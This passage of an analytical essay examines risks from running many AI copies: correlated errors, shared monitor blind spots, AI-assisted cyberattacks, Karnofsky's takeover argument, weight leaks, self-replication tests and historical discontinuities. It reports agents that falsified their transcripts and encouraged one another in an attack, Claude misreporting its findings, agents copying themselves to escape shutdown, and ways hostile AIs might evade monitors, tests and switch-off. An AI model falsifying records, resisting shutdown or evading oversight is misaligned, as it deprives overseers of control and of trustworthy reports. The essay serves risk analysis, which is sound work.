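The inquiry had several limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators. The questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not question the internal model. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free computing worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that wanting to keep developers willing to invite outsiders affected some of their editing decisions.

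There was also so much text that the investigators had to use AI to read it, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found small, obvious falsifications in about 7 per cent of transcripts, but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

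### Shared flaws

Copies can also fail together without exchanging messages. The simplest measure of this is how many independent judges a group of copies is equivalent to.

Suppose *N* judges each estimate something, and their errors all have the same variance *σ*², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the variance to *σ*² ÷ *N*. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if one judge's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average is then

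*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *N*

The number of independent judges who would do equally well is therefore

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation (*ρ*) of only 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent judges. As the number of copies grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*, so a million copies would also be equivalent to about 10.

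| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly the errors of copies of one model were correlated in simulated betting markets. Instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7, so ten instances were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 instances chose the correct answer between 66 and 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single instance, which scored 70 per cent.

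When the researchers compared instances of different models, the correlation fell to 0.40. Giving ten instances of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The researchers traced much of the correlation to *preference optimisation*, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that people or other models have rated more highly. In one 70-billion-weight model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so leaving it out would make the model less accurate.

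These were small models answering two-choice questions from a test built around common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more likely. The problem probably persists in better models, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined more than 350 models, and according to Begin and colleagues' summary, the more capable models made more correlated errors.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more basic problem: the result depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and half are easy, and every model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each hard question wrong and a 10 per cent chance of getting each easy one wrong. Even if two models err independently on each question, their errors over the whole test have a correlation of about 0.5, because both do worse on the hard half. An analyst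 who accounts for difficulty would find no excess agreement.

The right measure depends on the purpose. The full correlation suits someone who relies on a majority vote, since the vote will usually be wrong on the hard questions whatever the reason. Finding out whether copies are worse than people requires comparing them with people, who also tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Begin and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so we can't tell from their figure of 0.7 how much worse a panel of copies is than a panel of humans.

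### Monoculture and simultaneous failure

Farmers call a field planted with a single crop a monoculture, and a disease that can kill one plant in it can often kill them all. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to algorithms in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere, whereas employers who evaluate applicants separately may spot what others missed. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument to systems that different organisations build on the same underlying model or training data.

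Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes it more likely that many happen on the same day. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent that fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, ten hospitals have a failure each day. If the failures are independent, the number will almost never exceed 25, and a small reserve of staff could cover them. If the agents all fail together, none of the hospitals has a failure on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 need help at once. After a long period without failures, the hospitals might also decide that they don't need a reserve.

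Real deployments fall between these extremes, because instances receive different inputs and work under different instructions. The most dangerous shared flaws are those someone can trigger on purpose. An attacker who finds a message that makes one instance ignore its instructions can send the same message to all the others.

### The safety benefits of copying

Copying also gives developers ways to make AI safer that wouldn't work on people. A developer that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can correct the weights once and replace every running instance, while retraining a profession can take a generation. This doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and a central update can also spread a new fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within an hour and a half,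 but many of the machines could no longer start, so staff had to repair them by hand.

A developer can also test a model in far more situations than any person could go through. Every test can begin from the same state, and the results apply to every other instance with the same weights and software. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in such situations is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 30,000 tests without a failure, for example, we could be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But if people then used the model ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day at that rate.

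The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt the first assumption, because agents that might have given up on an impossible task if working alone went much further after they found one another. Tests on single instances can therefore miss what a group will do.

Shulman suggests that well-tested copies could help rival countries trust each other. Each side could contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would return to its saved state after a visit so that it couldn't carry secrets home. Shulman adds that a government with billions of loyal copies could use the same methods to make a dictatorship permanent.

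Copies can check each other's work as well, as the reviewing instances did in Sumner's Bun project. Shared blind spots make this less effective than it looks. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Two independent monitors would both miss only 1 per cent. For two monitors whose errors have correlation *ρ*, and which each miss a share *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

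Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between instances of one model. At that level, about 7 per cent of cases would get past both monitors, so the second adds little. They found a correlation of 0.4 between different models, which would let about 5 per cent past both. These correlations come from quiz questions and could be quite different for monitoring.

A monitor may also notice a harmful action and let it pass. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were working alongside others that could have objected, but they usually encouraged one another. In at least one exception, an agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data, and it dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test.

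Monitors built on a different model should share fewer blind spots with the agents they watch. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give different answers in individual cases, so a developer may be able to use a different model without making the monitor worse. The developer then has to test and secure a second model, and a fix to one model doesn't fix the other.

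## Compared with dangerous people, organisations and states

Whether AI is more dangerous than humans depends on which humans we compare it with. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a gifted mathematician who sent or planted bombs for 17 years and killed three people. The Second World War killed about 70 million. Its leaders could do far more harm than Kaczynski because they had armies, factories and officials who obeyed them, while he worked alone in a cabin in Montana. They were not millions of times more intelligent or malicious than he was. To compare AI with people, we need to know what has limited harmful people and which of those limits copying removes.

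### The limits on harmful people

Many people who want to do great harm don't know how. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, and its attempts with biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. Copying a model doesn't add to its skills, but it can make them available to every user. Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take teams of experts and considerable resources. Equipment, materials and hands-on experience would still be hard to get.

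Copying does most to remove limits on manpower, at least for work at a computer. Someone with the weights of a capable model and enough chips could run thousands of copies as staff. But people would still have to do physical work, such as carrying, building and guarding, unless the copies controlled machines that could do it.

Every human helper is a possible informer. If each of *n* helpers has an independent chance *q* of giving a plan away, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, a plan with 10 helpers stays secret about 90 per cent of the time, and a plan with 100 helpers about 37 per cent.

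The formula doesn't fit copies of one model, because their choices are not independent. If one copy will help with a plot, most of the others probably will too, so a plot with 1,000 copies may be almost as secure as a plot with one. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human. But if a developer has trained a model well to refuse, a plotter may not find any copy that will help. A company that hosts a model can also monitor what every copy writes, whereas human accomplices can talk in private. Copying therefore helps most to keep a plot secret when the plotter runs the weights on their own machines.

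Governments need loyal helpers too. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. That October, security forces in Leipzig faced some 70,000 demonstrators and did not open fire. A government that used copies of an AI to read messages and control armed drones would need the consent of far fewer people. States already have plenty of skill and manpower, so the need for loyal helpers may be the most important limit that copying removes for them.

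Harmful people also have limited time. Copies of an AI can work around the clock and divide separate jobs among themselves, but experiments and deliveries still take just as long.

Capture or death usually ends a person's crimes. Kaczynski's ended in 1996, when the FBI arrested him after his brother recognised his writing. The police can still arrest someone who misuses AI. If the AI is misaligned, there may be nobody to arrest, and stopping one copy doesn't stop the others. A developer can stop every copy it hosts at once, which no police force can do to a gang, but it may not be able to stop copies run by others who have the model's weights.

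### Actors, attempts, success and damage

For misuse, we can write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product of four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the increases would multiply, and the total would rise about fivefold, to $51 million.

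Copying AI systems gives each actor more labour to make further attempts, which raises the chance that at least one works. Cheap labour may also attract new actors or help actors get more out of each success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures harm as yearly economic loss and compares three cases: little or no AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in two sets of hacking tests.

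They also treated the probability of success as a product, since an attack usually has several steps that must all work. An attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raised each step to 70 per cent, the attack would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. Modest help at every step can therefore matter more than a lot of help at one.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder experts, and partly to narrower uncertainty ranges in the estimates with AI, which lowered the averages.

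None of the four factors accounted for most of the change across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. This counts against the idea that copies are dangerous mainly because they let each attacker try more often. Reasons for the low estimates included a greater risk of police detection and a shortage of the infrastructure attacks need, and copying a model would not remove either.

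These estimates are weak evidence, though. Nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five different experts, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which the model also covered, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts.

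### Lone attackers and criminal groups

Self-copying programs let lone attackers reach many computers long before modern AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that disrupted about 6,000 computers, by common estimates a tenth of the internet. Defenders can stop such a program by blocking the few methods it uses to break in, but copies of an AI agent could look for others.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had low to medium skill and used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan the work. AWS judges that the operation would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

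The victims had neglected basic protections. Against better defences, the AI's plans failed repeatedly and the attacker moved on to easier targets. The attacker also left plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could read, which is how Amazon's investigators learned so much. In this case AI made up for a lack of manpower much better than for a lack of skill or secrecy. The campaign shows that reaching more targets can matter a great deal, despite the low estimates for attempts in the 2025 models.

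Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its examples include criminals Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

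Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how often criminals achieve this much. Criminal groups carried out large data thefts before they had AI agents, but agents let them work faster and with fewer people. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. However, the FortiGate attacker's failures suggest that skill still matters against well-defended targets.

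### A state campaign run mostly by AI

The best-documented case of a state using AI at scale is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used instances of Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

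Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work and their effort was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

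At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day. Ordinary hacking software can send requests just as fast, so the rate is less remarkable than the fact that a model chose many of the steps.

Claude also made mistakes that a human team would probably have made less often. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though newer models may make fewer of them.

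Outsiders can't easily verify the share of work done by AI. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and its report contains no logs or technical data that others could check. Some researchers doubted the claim at the time, according to Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). The share also doesn't measure how important each task was, and the operators' few decisions, such as which organisations to attack, may have mattered more than hours of routine work.

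In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes another espionage group, which it links to Russia. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security products began to recognise its tools, AI agents rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. Detection used to slow attackers down because people had to replace the detected tools, so automating that work takes away one of the defenders' advantages.

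In both cases, AI let a state's hackers do more without adding staff. Neither case shows AI doing more harm than a state could do by hiring more hackers, and the harm in each was far less than states can do with armies or nuclear weapons.

### Defenders can use copies too

Defenders can also run copies, and large companies and governments have far more money to spend on computing than most criminals. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data in its investigation of GTG-1002. The number of copies an attacker can run therefore means little unless it is compared with the number defenders are running.

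In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each. He concluded that there is no single answer. Some of the arguments bear on copying. Attackers need only one success, so they gain from repeated tries. But defenders design their own systems and can monitor everything on them, which is work that many copies of an AI could share. A software company could have thousands of instances look for flaws in a program before releasing it.

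Small organisations might gain most, because they can't afford skilled security teams today. But they would have to install the fixes the copies produced, and many of the FortiGate victims had not taken far simpler precautions. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get access to it, while defenders have to get millions of people to update their systems.

Defence is harder outside computing. Copies of an AI could help to design a vaccine against a new disease, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to people. Defenders would therefore be at a disadvantage even if they had as many copies as the attackers.

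### Whether human-level copies could defeat humanity

The comparison with humanity as a whole needs a different argument, since a takeover of the whole world has no precedent. Karnofsky makes this argument in the Cold Takes essay, where "defeat" means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. It has six steps:

1. Developers build an AI that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do.
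2. The computers that trained it can run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money and find ways to use computers more efficiently, which pays for still more copies, until their economy is at least as large as the human one.
4. The copies work together against humanity.
5. Some of them gain control of property and servers that people can't or won't shut down.
6. From there, they build or take over enough military power to overpower everyone else.

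Developers are working towards the first step. The number of copies in the second is very uncertain, but a smaller population could grow if the third step holds. That growth would be slower than Karnofsky suggests if the copies had to wait for new chips and power stations. He assumes the fourth step for the sake of argument. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the last two steps, and he answers four common objections to them.

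Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers, the most obvious defence, might not stop hostile AIs. He expects them to behave well until they can win, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, companies would use them throughout the economy because they are profitable, and might even put them in charge of robots and weapons. The AIs could get people to rent servers for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. Once they had a secure base, countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

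A workforce of a million AIs would be hard to hide physically. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 15 human-equivalent workers per chip, it would need about 67,000 chips. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the total would be more than 90 megawatts, about as much electricity as 75,000 American homes use. Inspectors could find a site of that size, but it might look like any other data centre. The AIs would also have to hide their intentions from developers, who can test thousands of instances by giving them fake opportunities to rebel. Convincing tests would be a strong safeguard, but models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

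Limiting the number of AIs might not be enough either. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from Carl Shulman, describes a world with plenty of computing power and few AIs using it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, a single escaped AI could rent or break into servers and multiply with little competition. This is less likely when paying customers already use most of the chips.

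Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could hire people, operate machines remotely and make money online. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He argues that we would have reason to worry about these humans, so we should worry about AIs too.

The reply is reasonable, but relying on human helpers brings back the limits that copying was supposed to remove. People can refuse, report the plan or get caught, and the more people are involved, the less likely the plan is to stay secret. Helpers who don't know whom they are working for are less likely to report it, but it would be hard to keep thousands of people ignorant of that while they built weapons. Robots would avoid this problem, so the danger would grow as machines took over more physical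 work.

People also object that rival AIs would balance one another. Karnofsky replies that a balance between companies or countries doesn't help if the AIs on every side prefer to work with each other against humans. This reply follows from the assumption in step 4 but doesn't support it. If only one developer's model turned hostile, the others could be used for defence and would probably have most of the world's chips. The objection is therefore stronger than Karnofsky allows. The objection would fail if developers all trained their models in similar ways and so gave them the same hidden aims, or if the hostile copies made a deal with the other models.

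The last of the four objections is that warning signs would let people stop a takeover early. Karnofsky expects some warnings, including AIs that steal, lie or break into systems, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. Civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of warning he describes, and the world kept using AI. But developers can respond to a warning by fixing the problem or restricting what agents may do, even if nobody gives up the technology.

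Karnofsky gives less attention to the copies' need for hardware that people make and maintain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Technicians have to replace failed parts, and the newest chips come from a few factories that rely on suppliers in many countries. Copies that destroyed this industry would gradually lose their own computers, unless robots could already run everything from mines to chip factories.

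A population of AI copies can be huge and still depend on the people it would need to defeat. This is mainly an objection to an early takeover. Hostile AIs could wait until automation could replace human workers, and Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes forcing people to keep working. But waiting would give people more time to discover the plan.

Claims of severe harm and claims of permanent defeat need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors who could adapt and rebuild. An argument that humans would go extinct has to explain why all of them would fail. Karnofsky thinks civilisation is robust, because it came through two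 world wars without coming close to collapse. He worries about AI because it could make plans and develop technology as people do, while outnumbering them and controlling more resources.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Switching off a model works only if somebody controls all the copies of its weights. A developer that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and stop the service. It loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone else holds.

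This can happen deliberately, when a developer releases an open-weight model, or through theft or a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. At 1 gigabit per second, the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights would take a little over an hour to transfer. A developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. At 1 gigabyte an hour, the same transfer would take about three weeks, giving staff time to notice.

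Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it stopped refusing most harmful requests. Meta had spent far more on making the model safe, but the safeguards were part of the weights, which people could edit.

Dangerous knowledge has always been hard to withdraw once it is public. A model that can't be withdrawn is more like an assistant than a leaked document, because it can do some of the work itself, whereas someone using a leaked manual has to understand it first.

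A leaked model's relative power may decline with time, because it keeps the same abilities unless someone trains it further, while defenders get newer models and fix the flaws it could exploit. This helps more in computer security, where people can update software, than against threats such as disease, because nobody can update the human body in the same way. Anyone who holds the weights also needs chips to run them, so governments and cloud companies may still be able to limit the number of instances after a leak.

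### Tests of self-replication

An AI that could copy its own weights to other computers might not need human help to become irrecoverable. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested self-replication with agents built on two open-weight models. They told each agent to replicate itself on the same device and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine trials out of ten, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five out of ten. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent for the Qwen agent and from 24 to 76 per cent for the Llama agent.

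Neither agent ever refused the instruction. Some failures were basic. In one trial, the agent shut down the program running its own model because it suspected the program was causing a conflict.

The researchers extended the test to 32 agents, each built on a different model, in Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each agent had ten trials at making a working copy of itself on a target machine it had access to, and eleven succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models generally did better, with success rates rising from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

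Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on another task detected that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. This is evidence that agents can copy themselves as a step towards another goal, though the researchers had set up the situation to test for this.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure four abilities an AI would need to spread by itself: obtaining money and other resources, getting hold of its weights, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did this for only nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that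 would last. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat, but were improving quickly.

The Fudan University results look more alarming than the institute's because the Fudan agents had an easier task. Pan and colleagues provided the machines, and the agents already had access to their own weights. Nobody was trying to stop them, and they didn't have to pay for anything. Agents that use a hosted model can't copy themselves in this way unless they first steal the weights, since a copy of the surrounding software would stop working when the developer switched off its servers.

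Outside a laboratory, a population of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one lasting replacement before somebody removes it or it runs out of money. If that average is *R*, the population multiplies by *R* each generation. After ten generations, 1,000 copies become about 2,600 if *R* is 1.1, but dwindle to about 350 if *R* is 0.9. The Fudan tests show that an agent can make a copy under favourable conditions, but not whether *R* would be above 1 when owners are trying to remove the copies.

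The cost of computing makes it harder for more capable models to spread. A copy the size of Kimi K2.6 would need at least seven H100 chips to hold its weights. If each chip rented for 2 dollars an hour, the copy would have to earn or steal about 340 dollars a day to keep running. A model small enough for an ordinary computer could spread more cheaply but would be less capable.

All of these tests used models from early 2025 or before. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which is harder than using a machine that researchers provided. The older results therefore probably understate how well current models could gain access to new computers. The break-in provides no evidence that copies could pay for their own computing or survive for months while people tried to remove them.

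## What a discontinuity is, and whether AI progress shows one

Models improved so quickly that the replication tests of early 2025 were out of date within about a year. But a technology can improve fast for decades along the same curve, so fast progress alone is not a discontinuity. AI could be a discontinuity in any of four ways, leaving aside how fast people adopt it.

### Four meanings

"Discontinuity" can mean a *jump off trend*, which is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, the SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It can also mean a *change of slope*, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Soon after the printing press was invented, for instance, book output began to double every 43 years instead of every 104. Other meanings are a new *growth mode* for the whole economy,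 as when industry took over from farming, and a *difference in kind*, such as the first powered aeroplane.

A technology can be one of these without being another. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size without a change of slope, since apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was a new kind of machine, but it reached only about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners a few years later. AI could similarly do a new kind of work while its test scores rose at the expected rate, or its progress could speed up without a jump from any one model. Researchers can use records of past technical progress to test for jumps and changes of slope.

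### How to measure a jump

The most thorough search for jumps is by AI Impacts (2015), a group that researches how AI may develop. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and looked for historical data on some of them, leaving around fifty unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. For each new record, the researchers fit a trend to the earlier data, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and work out how long that trend would have taken to get as far:

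size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms.

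AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of more than 100 years large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is *robust*, meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point may be surprising only because nobody knew the trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and 100 years. A further 48 beat the best guess at a trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for this to mean much. Eight of the ten large jumps were:

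| Advance | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
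| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The other two were the George Washington Bridge in New York and the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt.

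The faster a field moves, the more improvement a year of progress represents. In the data AI Impacts used, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. Djoser's pyramid is 62.5 metres tall, but after such slow growth a much shorter one would also have counted as a large jump. AI presents the opposite problem, because it improves so fast that even a huge advance equals only a few years of progress.

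### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, even under the other trends its researchers tried, so the finding of a large jump does not depend on the choice of trend. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, so progress was also far faster after the jump than before it.

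The main cause was a new source of energy. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy per kilogram than chemical ones that even a crude nuclear bomb far outdoes any chemical explosive. Spending also rose abruptly, with the Manhattan Project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. Physicists mostly began to think such a weapon was plausible from about 1939. Small yearly budgets would have made little sense if it was clear that only an enormous project could succeed.

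Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often refer to a change within a nuclear pile, rather than to the jump in the power of explosives. As people add fissile material, a pile can go quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive, and Yudkowsky has used this as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. Grace points out that this change is unrelated to the jump in explosive power, which came from the gap between nuclear and chemical energy. The jump is therefore little evidence about whether an AI could suddenly start improving itself.

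Nuclear weapons show no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, the power of a ton of TNT cost roughly $6,000 to $10,000 from conventional explosives and about $17,000 from an early nuclear bomb, or $111,000 including development. This evidence is weak, partly because the conventional figures cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. But power per kilogram is the better measure of the danger, because a bomb light enough for a single aircraft to carry could destroy a city.

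### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

A jump can also come from steady underlying progress. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner.

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record because no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without landing. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Once planes had the range, the record reflected 16 years of improvements in speed all at once.

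The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The first one with enough range was bound to be much faster than every aeroplane. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump.

### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new method could not affect the record until it could make the whole crossing. Others happened because someone was willing to pay for extreme size or range. The ship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, was inaccurate and fired only a small payload. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductor followed discoveries in basic physics.

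Jumps were most common in metrics of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These metrics averaged 2.0 large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for all the others, when less certain cases are included. None of the six measures of a product's main performance had a large jump. Although six is a small sample, this gives some reason to expect narrow AI abilities to jump more often than overall ability.

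Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress to follow.

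### The dispute over how common jumps are

In the AI Impacts collection, 32 per cent of trends had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose cases that looked abrupt, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

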